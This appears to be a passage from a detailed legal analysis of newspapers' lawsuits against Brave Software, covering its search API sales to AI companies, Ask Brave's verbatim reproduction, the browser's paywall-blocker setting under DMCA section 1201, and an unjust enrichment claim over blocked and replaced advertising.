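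Brave did not name xAI in its 2025 complaint, but the list in that complaint was not meant to be complete. The newspapers may need documents from Brave or xAI to prove xAI's purchase.

The companies have said little about the suits. Spokespeople for Anthropic and xAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to Bot Mutiny. Perplexity's spokesman mocked the Times's legal bills and told The Verge that the suit contained "disinformation", but he didn't identify any false claim in the remark that Bot Mutiny quotes. He probably didn't mean the claim that Perplexity buys from Brave, given Brave's own filing.

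### Grounding and training

Most of this evidence concerns grounding. Brave told the court that its API lets a chatbot "step into the shoes of a Brave search engine user" at the moment it answers a question. Willison observed Claude doing this. In the February 2026 post that News Corp quotes, Brave said it supplied "most of the top-10 LLMs with real-time Web search data". Because Brave advertises this use, it has little reason to deny that AI companies ground answers in text from its index.

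There is less evidence of training, and most of it comes from Brave's marketing. Brave has named training as a common use of the API and used to sell storage rights for it. Novaknown reports that when Brave launched AI Grounding in August 2025, it listed "train foundation models" (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) among the uses. Five months earlier, Brave had told the court that licensing articles for training was "not the same thing Brave offers". Listing training as a reason to buy would make it difficult for Brave to argue that it sells search results and its customers decide what to do with them.

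According to Bot Mutiny, the Daily News plaintiffs quote a November 2023 post in which Brave wrote that Anthropic had used Brave's API "to train their latest model, Claude 2, on high-quality data". Brave wrote that the purpose was to improve Claude's grounded answers.

A developer can train a model in this way without trying to make it memorize the news. The developer gives the model many questions with search results, and adjusts it to pick out the relevant passages and answer from them. The dates fit this reading, since Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, two months after Brave launched the API. That left little time to gather a large part of the text for the model's initial training, but enough for a later stage that teaches the model to use search results. Anthropic could also have had access before the public launch.

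This kind of training still involves copying. If the search results included a Tribune article, Anthropic would have stored and processed the passage, perhaps many times. But the post doesn't show that any article from the four newspapers was among the results, or how long the passages were. It is also a supplier's description of its customer's work, which a marketing department may have simplified. Anthropic's training records would be much better evidence, but the newspapers would have to subpoena them because Anthropic isn't a defendant.

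### Ask Brave

Ask Brave bases its answers on passages from LLM Context. According to Brave's launch post, Ask Brave writes the answers with a version of Qwen3, a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba developed and released for anyone to download. Brave says LLM Context supports more than 22 million answers a day in Brave Search.

Brave credits the retrieved text for the quality of these answers. In November 2025 it put 1,500 real search queries to Ask Brave and four competitors and had two Claude models judge the results. Ask Brave came second to Grok and ahead of Google's AI Mode, ChatGPT and Perplexity. In a second round in June 2026 it came first. Brave concluded that good source material matters more than a powerful model. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the five products differ in both their models and their search systems. Brave's conclusion could still help the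 newspapers, who can quote the company as crediting its product's quality to text it collects from other people's websites.

In the example from the Daily News suit, Ask Brave reproduced more than 1,200 words of a Chicago Tribune article, according to Novaknown, which cites Katz's report on the suits. Brave had told the California court that the AI summaries on its results pages in early 2025 were "short, summarized answers". That description doesn't fit an answer of this length.

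A model could produce such an answer without having been trained on the article. If the retrieved passages contain most of the article, the model only has to copy them, which language models do accurately. What the example shows depends on what the tester typed. If an ordinary question about the news returned 1,200 words, readers could be getting Tribune articles this way without trying. If the tester asked for the full text, the example would mainly show that Brave hadn't stopped its model from complying.

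Brave could prevent long verbatim copying fairly easily. Its software has both the source passages and the answer, so it could compare them and cut off any long match before the reader sees it. This would also cut off some longer quotations that readers legitimately want, such as the text of a law.

### From one article to typical output

The two examples matter even if they are unusual. Each article is a separate copyrighted work, so a single near-complete copy can support a claim for that article. One example is enough to disprove a statement that a product never returns full text. But the newspapers' lawyers chose these examples, and a complaint doesn't have to include attempts that produced only a few sentences.

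OpenAI objected in court in 2024 that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles. Brave could make a similar objection about Ask Brave, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

The objection is weaker for the Search API, which retrieves stored text and doesn't need a language model to recall it. If the API returned almost all of one Times story, it should do the same for other stories of similar length, as long as Brave stores them in the same form and the customer uses the same settings and a similar kind of query.

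Customers' queries are rarely like that, though. A chatbot company wants an answer to a question, and by default LLM Context considers up to 20 pages per request. If all 20 shared the default allowance equally, each would supply about 300 words. An ordinary response might therefore contain several paragraphs from each of many newspapers and no complete article. The Times's 99.7% would be a poor guide to this copying, which would still add up to a lot over billions of requests.

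A fair test would put real users' questions about the news to each service at its default settings and record how much of each article came back word for word. Brave did something similar for its own comparison, and it could check those 1,500 answers against their sources. Its sample query, about whether an iPhone collects data when switched off, suggests that many of them are unrelated to news, so the newspapers would want a different sample.

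Records of what Brave sent would be better still, but they may not exist. Brave says it doesn't store or log queries, and it advertises "Zero Data Retention" to large customers. If Brave kept no record of the text it delivered, the newspapers would have to look for that text in the files of Anthropic, Perplexity and the other buyers.

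## The paywall blocker and the law against circumvention

The paywall blocker is a setting in the Brave browser that changes what readers can see on a page they have opened on the newspaper's own site. Unlike the Search API and Ask Brave, which deliver text that Brave has already collected, it doesn't need Brave's index. The newspapers challenge it under section 1201 of the DMCA.

### What the setting is

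According to Bot Mutiny, the Daily News plaintiffs say the browser includes a "Paywall blocker" that Brave promotes as a way to "Bypass Paywalls". They also allege that Brave advertises "hundreds of top publishers" as accessible through it, according to a Verge report quoted by Slashdot. Rijo describes the blocker as a setting that users switch on, so it is presumably off by default.

It is less clear who writes the paywall blocker's rules. Ad-blocking browsers rely on filter lists, files of rules that specify which parts of which pages to block or hide. Volunteers maintain many of these lists, and browser makers distribute them. In *Fox news Blocking Brave*, a thread on Brave's community forum, users recommend switching on an optional list called "Bypass Paywalls Clean". A pseudonymous outside developer makes a browser extension of the same name. The code-hosting site GitHub removed the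 extension in 2024 after the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, complained that it violated section 1201. Brave's current setting could be that list under a new name, or Brave could have written its own rules.

### Two kinds of paywall

An overlay paywall covers text that the newspaper's server has already sent, while a server-side paywall withholds the full text until a subscriber logs in. The Columbia Journalism Review draws this distinction in *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025).

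The difference matters because a browser can change how it displays an article it has received, but it can't display paragraphs that the newspaper never sent. One user in the forum thread found that the optional list got past a Fox News registration screen, but articles were still cut off. The server may have withheld the rest of the text, or a rule in the list may have been badly written.

Press reports on the complaints don't describe the four newspapers' paywalls or exactly what Brave's setting does to them. The circumvention count will depend largely on those details.

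### The two provisions

Rijo reports that both complaints invoke two parts of section 1201. Duke Law's *Casebook Chapter Fifteen* calls them the "user prohibition" and the "trafficking ban".

The user prohibition, section 1201(a)(1)(A), makes it illegal to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The statute defines circumventing a measure as decrypting a work, or otherwise acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in the ordinary course of its operation, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment" authorized by the owner to gain access to the work. One example is requiring readers to log in with a subscriber's password.

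The trafficking ban, section 1201(a)(2), makes it illegal to make, offer or provide a tool for getting past an access control. It covers a whole product as well as any "component, or part thereof", and the newspapers need to show only one of the following:

- Someone designed or produced the tool primarily for circumvention.
- The tool has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention.
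- The supplier markets the tool for circumvention.

Both provisions require an access control. If the newspapers' paywalls don't qualify, the whole count fails, whatever Brave wrote in its advertising.

### Does an overlay paywall control access?

A server-side paywall easily fits the definition, because nobody gets the article without logging in. But a browser setting probably can't defeat a well-built one. The dispute is therefore likely to be about overlay paywalls, and American courts have apparently not yet decided whether those fit the definition.

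Brave has a good argument, because its setting works only where the newspaper has already sent the article in readable form to anyone who asked for the page. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a case about printer cartridges, the Sixth Circuit held that section 1201 doesn't naturally cover a measure that "restricts one form of access but leaves another route wide open". It compared such a measure to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits later applied the same reasoning, as Saylor (2026), a federal judge in Massachusetts, explains in his *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, a ruling in the record companies' lawsuit against the AI music company Suno.

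On this view, an overlay is only a request about how the reader's browser should display text it already has. People often change how their browsers display pages, for instance by enlarging the type or blocking ads. In 2016, a newspaper trade group asked the Federal Trade Commission to ban software for "evading metered subscription systems and paywalls". EFF, a digital rights group, objected that parts of the request would threaten privacy tools and people's control over their own browsing.

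Brave can also cite a December 2025 ruling from the court now hearing its cases. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by Ziff Davis, a digital media publisher, that OpenAI had circumvented an access control by ignoring robots.txt. According to Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, this was the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. Stein compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. The ruling makes it hard for any publisher to use section 1201 against a crawler just for ignoring robots.txt. Brave would like the court to treat an overlay the same way, as an instruction that works only if the visitor's software follows it.

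The comparison with robots.txt has a weakness, because a robots.txt file doesn't stop anyone, whereas an overlay stops nearly every reader who uses an ordinary browser and doesn't subscribe. The statutory definition depends on what a measure requires in the ordinary course of its operation, and an overlay ordinarily requires a reader to log in. The measure doesn't have to be strong, either, since section 1201 would serve little purpose if it covered only measures that nobody could break. The trial judge in the leading New York case on DVD encryption, which the film industry won, rejected the argument that the encryption was too weak to count.

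The newspapers can also cite *Reddit v. SerpApi*, which the same New York court decided in July 2026. SerpApi sells a tool that automatically collects Google search results, and Reddit accused it of evading SearchGuard, a Google system that blocks automated visitors. SerpApi and its customer Perplexity argued that SearchGuard couldn't control access to the text because anyone could read it on Google. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents.

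Under the Reddit ruling, a newspaper can distinguish between visitors and still control access, so it can admit Google's crawler while turning away people who haven't paid. This helps the newspapers because many of them let search crawlers read articles that other visitors can't, which Brave might call another open route. The ruling helps less when the paywall is an overlay, because Google withheld its results from visitors that failed the test, while a newspaper with an overlay sends the article to everyone.

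A different ruling in a SerpApi case should matter less. On 20 July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed Google's section 1201 claims against SerpApi, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). The claims failed partly because Google was guarding other people's copyrighted material and hadn't shown that the owners authorized it to do so. The four newspapers say they own the articles, and they control their own paywalls.

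### The YouTube cases

The disputes most like one over an overlay paywall concern YouTube, which lets anyone watch a video but disguises the address of the underlying file to discourage downloading. Record companies say AI music developers got past this disguise, which they call a "rolling cipher", to collect songs for training. The developers answer that the cipher prevents only copying, not access. Section 1201 bans the act of defeating access controls, but for copy controls it bans only supplying the tools to defeat them.

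Two judges have let these claims proceed without deciding who is right. In New York, Hellerstein (2026) wrote in his *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* that he needed a fuller factual record to classify YouTube's measures. Saylor reached much the same result in the Suno case four months later. He added that *Lexmark* didn't apply there because nothing suggested that people could readily reach the recordings except through YouTube's player.

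The newspapers can argue more easily than the record companies that the technology being bypassed controls access, because a paywall restricts reading, which is hard to describe as anything but access. YouTube lets everyone watch for free, so its cipher looks like a restriction on copying. But the newspapers are worse off in that YouTube's cipher scrambles something, while a paywall overlay may leave the article's text unscrambled.

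The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind the New York court, could soon give more guidance. Yout, a website for downloading YouTube videos, asked a Connecticut federal court to declare its service legal and lost in 2022. It appealed, and the case was still pending in spring 2026, when TorrentFreak covered it in *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*. If the Second Circuit decides that free public availability defeats a section 1201 claim, Brave could argue that text sent to every visitor is publicly available too. A ruling for the record industry would make that argument much harder.

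For now, the newspapers' reading of the definition seems somewhat better than Brave's. An overlay ordinarily requires a login, and Congress based the test on how a measure ordinarily operates. But a judge who follows *Lexmark* closely could reasonably find that the overlay doesn't control access because the newspaper left the article accessible another way. The count should survive an early motion to dismiss if the complaints explain how the paywalls work, since Hellerstein and Saylor both wanted technical evidence before ruling.

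Metered paywalls allow each visitor a few free articles. If a newspaper's site mistakes a returning reader for a new one and offers another free article, Brave could compare the reader to the company in *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004). The New York court held that the company hadn't circumvented anything by using someone else's password, because it had gone through the login as designed, though without permission. The newspapers would reply that software that defeats the article count impairs the measure itself, which the definition of circumvention covers.

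### Who does the circumventing?

If the court finds that the paywalls are access controls, the newspapers would still have to show under the user prohibition that Brave circumvented them, even though a reader opened the page and switched on the setting.

Both sides could draw on the Reddit ruling. The judge allowed a user-prohibition claim against Perplexity, although SerpApi had built the tool, because Perplexity set the parameters for circumvention and "conduct[ed] the actual queries itself". The newspapers could argue that Brave likewise decides which sites the setting covers and what it does on each. But the reader, not Brave, chooses the article. The reader's computer requests it and, as far as the public descriptions show, also changes the page.

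The Ninth Circuit considered a similar question in 2026 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, in a case about an AI assistant's visits to Amazon.com. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to ask whether the user or the business controls what their tool does, and how much their own servers communicate with the websites it visits. The answers to both questions seem to favour Brave. But the court limited its ruling to that statute, so it is only a hint of how a judge might apply section 1201.

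The newspapers might try to hold Brave responsible for its users' circumvention. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reported Perplexity's argument in the Reddit case that the user prohibition doesn't allow this kind of secondary liability. The judge let the claim proceed on the theory that Perplexity was itself a circumventer. That theory fits Brave less well, so the user prohibition is probably the weaker half of the count.

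### Supplying the tool

The ban on trafficking in circumvention tools avoids this problem because a supplier can violate it without circumventing anything. It also doesn't matter much whether Brave wrote the filter rules.

The leading case is *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2001. Film studios sold encrypted DVDs and gave the decryption keys only to licensed makers of DVD players. Other people wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs, and Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted it on his website. The trial court ordered him to take it down and to stop linking to other sites that offered it, and the Second Circuit upheld the order. Corley violated the ban by posting a program he hadn't written, so Brave could also violate it by shipping someone else's filter list with its browser.

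Brave's best reply is that its product is a web browser, which hardly anyone would say was designed primarily for circumvention. This probably won't be enough, because the ban also covers parts of products, so the court can consider the setting alone. The name "Paywall blocker" doesn't suggest many other purposes. Brave could point out that the setting also removes screens that require an email address, like the one that annoyed the Fox News readers. Those screens might not protect anything the publisher sells, but free registration can also be an access control, since the definition requires an authorized process but not payment.

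The marketing test is worse for Brave. If the complaint quotes Brave correctly, the company promoted the setting with the word "bypass", one of the verbs Congress used to define circumvention. The slogan doesn't prove that an access control exists, because a company can call something a paywall without conceding that it meets a legal definition. But the slogan does make it difficult for Brave to argue that the feature has another purpose.

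The slogan is also hard to reconcile with Brave's statement to the California court that it never indexes paywalled content. That statement is easiest to defend if "paywall" excludes overlays, but Brave's promotion uses the word for any barrier that prompts readers to subscribe.

### Why fair use may not help

Fair use is central to Brave's defence of its search index, but it may not be a defence to this count. Corley argued that people needed DeCSS to make fair use of films they had bought. The Second Circuit answered that section 1201 concerns getting past the barrier, not what someone does with the work afterwards. It also found no constitutional right to copy a work by the method or in the format a fair user prefers.

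Critics think this gives copyright owners too much power. UCLA ITLP (2023), a technology law institute, argued in a court brief that section 1201 violates the First Amendment because it has no fair use defence. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a broad constitutional challenge to the law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some users from the ban on circumvention, but can't exempt suppliers from the trafficking ban. Brave would therefore need the Second Circuit or the Supreme Court to change the case law.

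Brave may do better with the narrower argument that section 1201 does not apply when the circumvention has no connection to copyright infringement. Courts disagree on this. The Federal Circuit required a connection in a 2004 case about garage door openers, but the Ninth Circuit declined to require one in 2010. The judge in the Reddit case did not decide the question because Reddit's allegations met the requirement anyway.

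Whether the law against circumvention requires a connection to infringement could decide the outcome for the paywall blocker. Copyright gives an owner no exclusive right to control reading, and the newspaper's server sent the copy of the article on the reader's screen. If the law requires a connection, Brave can say that its users read without paying but infringed nothing. The newspapers might answer that they permitted the reader's computer to copy the article only as part of a page that kept it covered. That answer seems strained, and if the court required a connection, the absence of infringement might be Brave's strongest defence.

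### What a violation could cost

A plaintiff who wins under Section 1203 can choose either its actual losses plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each "act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer, or performance of service". Statutory damages for copyright infringement depend instead on the number of works infringed.

The size of the award therefore depends on what the court counts. If Brave's users had opened a million of the newspapers' articles with the setting on, and the court held Brave liable for each one, the award would be between $200 million, about twice Brave's reported annual revenue, and $2.5 billion. If the court instead treated the setting as one product that Brave offered, the award could be $2,500. If it counted each copy of the browser that Brave supplied with the setting, the award would also be very large.

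According to AI CERTs (2026), SerpApi used this arithmetic in its defence against Google, citing a hypothetical liability of $7 trillion to argue that the claim was disproportionate. Brave could make the same argument about any method that counts individual page views.

The newspapers might also struggle to prove how much the setting was used. It works on readers' own machines, and Brave probably doesn't record who uses it, since the company sells privacy. The newspapers may not be able to tell from their servers either, because the Brave browser identifies itself to websites much as Google's Chrome does. Section 1203 also lets a court reduce the damages if the violator had no reason to think it was breaking the law. Brave could argue that the case law is unsettled, although the News/Media Alliance's complaint to GitHub gave browser makers some warning.

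An injunction would be simpler, and section 1203 allows one. Brave could comply by removing the setting from its browser, without losing any of the text it sells to AI companies.

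## The claim over blocked and replaced advertising

Brave's ad blocking is on by default, so it affects nearly everyone who uses the browser, while the paywall setting affects only readers who turn it on. In the fifth count of each complaint, the newspapers object that Brave blocks their ads while selling its own, and they ask for the money under New York's law of unjust enrichment.

### Which ads the browser blocks

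An article page on the Chicago Tribune's website usually arrives with empty spaces for ads. Code in the page makes the browser request an ad for each space from another company's server. That request often starts an automated auction among advertisers, and the newspaper gets a share of the winning bid. Other code, called a tracker, records what the reader looks at on many websites, which helps advertisers decide how much to bid.

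Brave's blocking feature, Shields, stops these requests. Brave says Shields is on by default for every site. The default setting blocks third-party trackers and, in Brave's words, "the third-party ads that depend on them". A third party is any company other than the one whose site the reader has opened. Because the browser never requests the ad, no auction takes place and the newspaper earns nothing from the space.

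Brave generally doesn't block ads that the newspaper delivers from its own website. The company explains in *How do I use Shields while browsing?* that it blocks only tracking, "and this includes most ads", so that it doesn't have to decide whether something like a sponsored blog post is an ad. Users can choose an Aggressive setting that also blocks a site's own ads. Even by default, Brave blocks some requests to the site itself when it considers them harmful or unwanted.

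In principle, a newspaper could still show its ads to Brave users by delivering them itself. But it would lose much of the outside technology that sells ad space automatically and measures who saw which ads, and advertisers might pay less as a result.

The same default doesn't block Brave's search ads, since Brave serves them on its own search site. Brave tells people who don't want to see them to pay for its premium search service or switch Shields to Aggressive. Brave can fairly say that it applies the same rule to itself as to everyone else, but the rule suits a company that owns both the browser and the search engine much better than a newspaper that relies on outside ad sellers.

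### Where Brave's own ads appear

Brave began selling ads in 2019, three years after launching its browser. It now sells them in three places, which its advertising chief, Jean-Paul Schmetz, discussed in AdExchanger's March 2026 interview *Why Ad-Blocking Browser Brave Introduced Its Own Ads*.

Search ads appear at the top of Brave Search's results. Advertisers buy search terms, and Schmetz said Brave chooses each ad using only the query and the user's country. Amazon and Dell were among the brands that tested this format before its full launch in 2024, according to PPC Land's *Brave blocks your ads and sells its own*. New-tab ads fill the background of a newly opened tab, and Brave targets them only by country.

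Notification ads are short messages that pop up while a person is browsing. On Windows they appear in the bottom right corner of the screen, according to Brave's 2022 media kit for advertisers. Only people who have joined the Brave Rewards program get them. Brave says the browser matches these ads to each user on the user's own device and sends no personal data off it.

Advertisers pay Brave for all three. When the rewards program launched, participating users received 70% of the revenue from the ads they saw and Brave kept 30%, according to AdExchanger's *Brave Launches Ad And Rewards Platform, Pitting The Browser Against Ad Tech*. Brave pays users in Basic Attention Token, a cryptocurrency that they can exchange for other currencies or give to websites and creators, including newspapers. Brave doesn't mention any share of its current ad revenue that goes to publishers automatically.

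AdExchanger's *Braving The Elements; How Will The Agents Be Paid?* put Brave's revenue at $25 million for the first quarter of 2025, mostly from search ads. At that rate, Brave would make $100 million a year, which suggests that Novaknown was right to treat the disputed $100 million as Brave's total revenue. If so, Brave earned less than half of that sum by selling text to AI companies, and the newspapers' advertising count concerns a larger part of its business than their complaint about the Search API does.

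### Replacement, and the plan Brave dropped

Several reports on the lawsuits describe Brave as replacing the newspapers' ads. Rijo writes of advertising that Brave "substitutes for theirs", and Hüber's *Browser*, an article for the German technology site ComputerBase, lists ad replacement among the allegations. None of the formats Brave sells today puts an ad in the space where the Tribune's would have been, though a reader could easily take the reports to mean that. Search ads appear on Brave's own site, new-tab ads on a page with no publisher, and notifications in a separate window. In 2019 Brave wrote that its ads "do not replace current Web page ads" and called them "separate and supplemental".

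Brave once planned to put ads inside publishers' pages. An early version of its website described a "Replace Ads" mode, and Brave promised each site "a large share of the revenue" from ads shown on its pages. According to Business Insider, the site would get about 55%, Brave 15%, the company serving the ads 15%, and the user the rest.

On 7 April 2016, 17 publishers representing more than 1,200 American newspapers sent Brave a letter calling its plan to replace advertising "blatantly illegal", according to the Newspaper Association of America's *Digital Publishers Put Brave Software on Notice for Substituting Ads* (2016). CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Browser Brave Draws Fire from Major News Publishers* (2016) reported that The New York Times was one of the 17. The publishers argued that the plan would infringe their copyrights and trademarks, breach their websites' terms of use and amount to unfair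 competition. They also threatened to seek up to $150,000 for each work, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Ad Blocking Browser Brave is "Blatantly Illegal," says NAA* (2016).

Brave replied that the letter was "the first shot in a war on all ad-blockers", as quoted in CIO's *U.S. newspapers threaten to sue Brave browser maker over ad-blocking scheme*. The publishers didn't sue over the plan, and by 2019 Brave was selling ads that appeared outside their pages.

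Brave may argue that the Times waited ten years to sue. The newspapers have a good answer, since Brave changed its plan after the letter and built most of its advertising business later. New York allows at most six years for unjust enrichment claims, and often only three when the plaintiff seeks money, so the newspapers cannot recover for the earliest ads even if Brave's argument about delay fails.

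"Replacement" is accurate in a looser, economic sense. Advertisers can no longer reach a Brave user through most of the ads on the Tribune's site, but they can reach the same person by paying Brave. Their ad may appear as a notification while that person is reading the Tribune. PPC Land quotes Vishveshwar Jatain, who took part in an online discussion of the AdExchanger interview, calling this "the most brazenly parasitic monetization model on the modern internet". Jatain also wondered why publishers hadn't gone to court, and four of them sued Brave seven months later.

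The newspapers' claim depends on this economic sense of replacement, which is harder to prove than the sense most people will take from the headlines. If Brave sold ads inside Tribune articles, each sale would be clearly connected to the Tribune. The connection is much looser when Brave shows a hotel ad to someone who searches for Amsterdam on Monday and reads the Tribune on Tuesday.

### What unjust enrichment requires

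The textbook case of unjust enrichment is a bank that credits money to the wrong account. The account holder may have done nothing wrong but still has to return the money. Under decisions of New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, a plaintiff has to show that:

1. the defendant gained something;
2. the gain came at the plaintiff's expense; and
3. "equity and good conscience" don't allow the defendant to keep it.

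The newspapers want the advertising revenue that Brave earned while blocking their ads, according to Rijo. Brave's gain is easy to show because it sells ads. The dispute will be about the other two requirements and whether federal law allows this claim.

### Why the newspapers disclaim copying

Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces, or preempts, state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. Without it, a publisher that lost a copyright case because the defendant's copying was fair use could sue again over the same copying under New York law. To avoid preemption, the newspapers state that the fifth count "does not depend on any copying, reproduction, or distribution."

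In the Second Circuit, federal copyright law preempts a state claim if the work involved is a type that copyright covers, as newspaper articles are, and the claim protects a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights. A claim can survive if the plaintiff must also prove an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

Unjust enrichment claims have done badly under this test. In *Briarpatch v. Phoenix Pictures* (2004), a dispute over the film rights to the novel *The Thin Red Line*, the plaintiff argued that its claim differed from a copyright claim because it had to prove enrichment. The Second Circuit held that this difference wasn't enough to avoid preemption. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the song-lyrics website Genius accused Google of showing lyrics copied from its pages. The Second Circuit found Genius's claims preempted, including the one for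 unjust enrichment. That ruling isn't binding precedent, but it shows how the court reads *Briarpatch*.

In both cases, the defendant had profited by using a work, and the enrichment claim would have failed without that use. The newspapers' fifth count doesn't depend on such a use. If Brave had never crawled a page and had sold only a browser that blocks ads and shows its own in new tabs, the newspapers could still bring the same complaint about advertising. Their disclaimer is convenient for them, but it therefore also seems accurate.

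A judge will look past the wording, though, and in the quoted sentence the newspapers leave out two of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, to adapt a work and to display it publicly. *Briarpatch* itself concerned adaptation. Brave could argue that the newspapers really object to its showing readers a modified version of their pages, with the articles but not the ads. It could add that the Times and the other publishers called ad replacement copyright infringement in 2016. The newspapers would answer that the 2016 plan was to put new ads into their pages, which Brave doesn't do now.

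Brave could argue that federal copyright law preempts the state claim while denying that blocking an ad infringes copyright. Preemption covers more than copyright protects, so federal law can displace a state claim and leave the plaintiff with no remedy under either. In *Barclays v. Theflyonthewall.com* (2011), the Second Circuit held that federal law preempted investment banks' state-law claim against a website that reported their stock recommendations. The banks complained that the site was free-riding on their expensive research, but the court let it continue reporting the recommendations.

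To show that Brave's gain is unjust, the newspapers will want to tell the court how much their journalism costs and how Brave profits from readers who come for it. The more they rely on this argument, the more the count resembles the claim the banks lost in that case. If they leave the journalism out, they have to explain why blocking an ad is unfair, and no American court appears to have held that it is. The count should probably survive preemption if the newspapers keep to advertising, but doing so makes the rest of the claim harder to prove.

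### Whether Brave gained at the newspapers' expense

When Brave blocks an ad, the newspaper loses money but Brave earns nothing. Brave earns money later, when it sells its own ads. The newspapers have to connect their loss to those sales, presumably by arguing that people choose Brave because it removes ads, and that Brave then sells advertisers access to those people.

The newspapers' losses from blocked ads don't match Brave's revenue from its own ads. Schmetz told AdExchanger that publishers can't afford Brave's search ads because they would pay about $1 for a click and earn only $5 per thousand ad views. At that rate, the Tribune loses two cents when a reader uses Brave to open an article with four ads. If the same reader later clicks a Brave search ad for a hotel, Brave might earn a dollar, but the hotel probably wouldn't have spent that dollar on advertising in the Tribune.

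Over a year, however, the Tribune could have lost more on a devoted reader than Brave earned from that reader's entire use of its products. Brave had about 100 million monthly users in late 2025, so revenue of $100 million comes to roughly a dollar per user. A reader who opened 100 Tribune articles with four ads each would have been worth $2 in advertising to the newspaper. A claim for unjust enrichment can recover only what Brave gained, and most of Brave's dollar per user has no particular connection with newspapers.

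New York's highest court has read the "expense" requirement fairly strictly. In *E.J. Brooks v. Cambridge Security Seals* (2018), a manufacturer sought the development costs that a rival had saved by using the manufacturer's secret process. The court held that New York law didn't allow damages to be measured that way, even though the rival had done something wrong. The newspapers aren't asking for saved costs, but Brave could use the decision to argue that its benefit has to correspond to a loss of theirs.

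Notification ads are the newspapers' best example. Brave can show one while a subscriber is reading the Tribune, competing with the ads the Tribune would have shown. The matching on the reader's device may also use the person's reading history, which could include the newspaper's own pages. But under the 2019 terms Brave passes 70% of this revenue to readers, so if an advertiser spends $10 on notifications, Brave has $3 to give up. Brave may keep records of what advertisers paid, but its privacy design makes it unlikely that anyone can establish which notifications appeared over a newspaper's site.

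The newspapers may not have good records of their losses either. Ad blockers often stop the scripts that websites use to count visitors, so some visits are missing from a newspaper's statistics. Ad-Shield reported that blocking tools stopped these scripts on 62% of the page views it studied, according to PPC Land's summary of the research. Ad-Shield sells publishers ways to recover blocked ads, so it has an interest in a high figure. The newspapers can't fill the gap with server records, which don't reliably distinguish Brave from Chrome.

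Brave could also argue that its users would have blocked the ads anyway. Free ad-blocking extensions exist for most browsers, and people who choose Brave presumably dislike ads more than most, so without Brave many of them would install an extension and the newspapers would still get nothing. This argument reduces the loss that the newspapers can trace to Brave, but it doesn't defeat the claim, because some people probably use Brave for other reasons and never turn off its default ad blocking.

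### How close the two sides have to be

A New York plaintiff doesn't need a contract with the defendant, but the connection between them can't be too remote. In *Sperry v. Crompton* (2007), a tire buyer sued manufacturers of rubber chemicals, alleging that they had fixed prices. The Court of Appeals held that too many links separated him from the manufacturers.

*Georgia Malone v. Rieder* (2012) is worse for the newspapers. A property consultant prepared research for a client, who allegedly failed to pay for it and sold it to a rival broker. The broker used it to earn a commission, but the court dismissed the consultant's claim against the broker because the two had never dealt with each other.

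The newspapers and Brave have no business relationship either. An advertiser pays Brave, Brave provides software to a reader, and the reader visits the newspaper. The newspapers can reply that their connection to Brave is direct, since its software acts on their pages every time a Brave user opens one. They have also been in contact with Brave, at least through the Times's letters. But the Court of Appeals was looking for dealings that might lead one side to rely on the other, and the letters demanded that Brave stop, which is close to the opposite.

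The same court also refuses to let plaintiffs use unjust enrichment to fix defects in their other claims. In *Corsello v. Verizon* (2012), building owners complained that Verizon had attached equipment to their walls without paying. The court threw out their unjust enrichment claim because it was redundant if their other claims succeeded and couldn't fix their defects if they failed. Brave could suggest that the newspapers didn't plead a conventional tort, such as interference with their advertising contracts, because they couldn't prove one. The newspapers would say that their unjust enrichment claim isn't redundant because no other count covers ad blocking.

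Brave may also dispute that New York law applies to two of the plaintiffs, since the Tribune is in Illinois, the Orlando Sentinel is in Florida, and Brave is in California. Florida's rule is stricter because it requires the plaintiff to have conferred a benefit directly on the defendant, and it is hard to see what benefit the Orlando Sentinel gave Brave directly.

Remoteness looks like a bigger threat to the count than preemption. Brave can raise it in a motion to dismiss, before the parties exchange documents, and the court may be able to decide it from the newspapers' own description of how the business works.

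### Ads over other companies' pages

Publishers have sued before over software that showed ads to their readers. In June 2002, The New York Times, The Washington Post, Dow Jones and several others sued Gator, whose free program stored passwords and filled in online forms. The program also tracked which websites people visited and opened ads on top of those sites. Gator sold the ads and shared none of the revenue with the sites. In July, a federal judge in Virginia ordered Gator to stop showing ads over the publishers' sites while the case continued. The two sides settled in early 2003 on undisclosed terms.

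Like Brave's notifications, Gator's pop-ups appeared in a separate window while a person read a newspaper's site. Brave goes further than Gator did, because it removes the newspapers' own ads instead of just covering them. But the judge in the Gator case explained very little in the order, and the case settled before any court decided the publishers' claims. In September 2003, another judge of the same court ruled the other way in U-Haul's suit against a similar company, WhenU, emphasizing that people had chosen to install the program.

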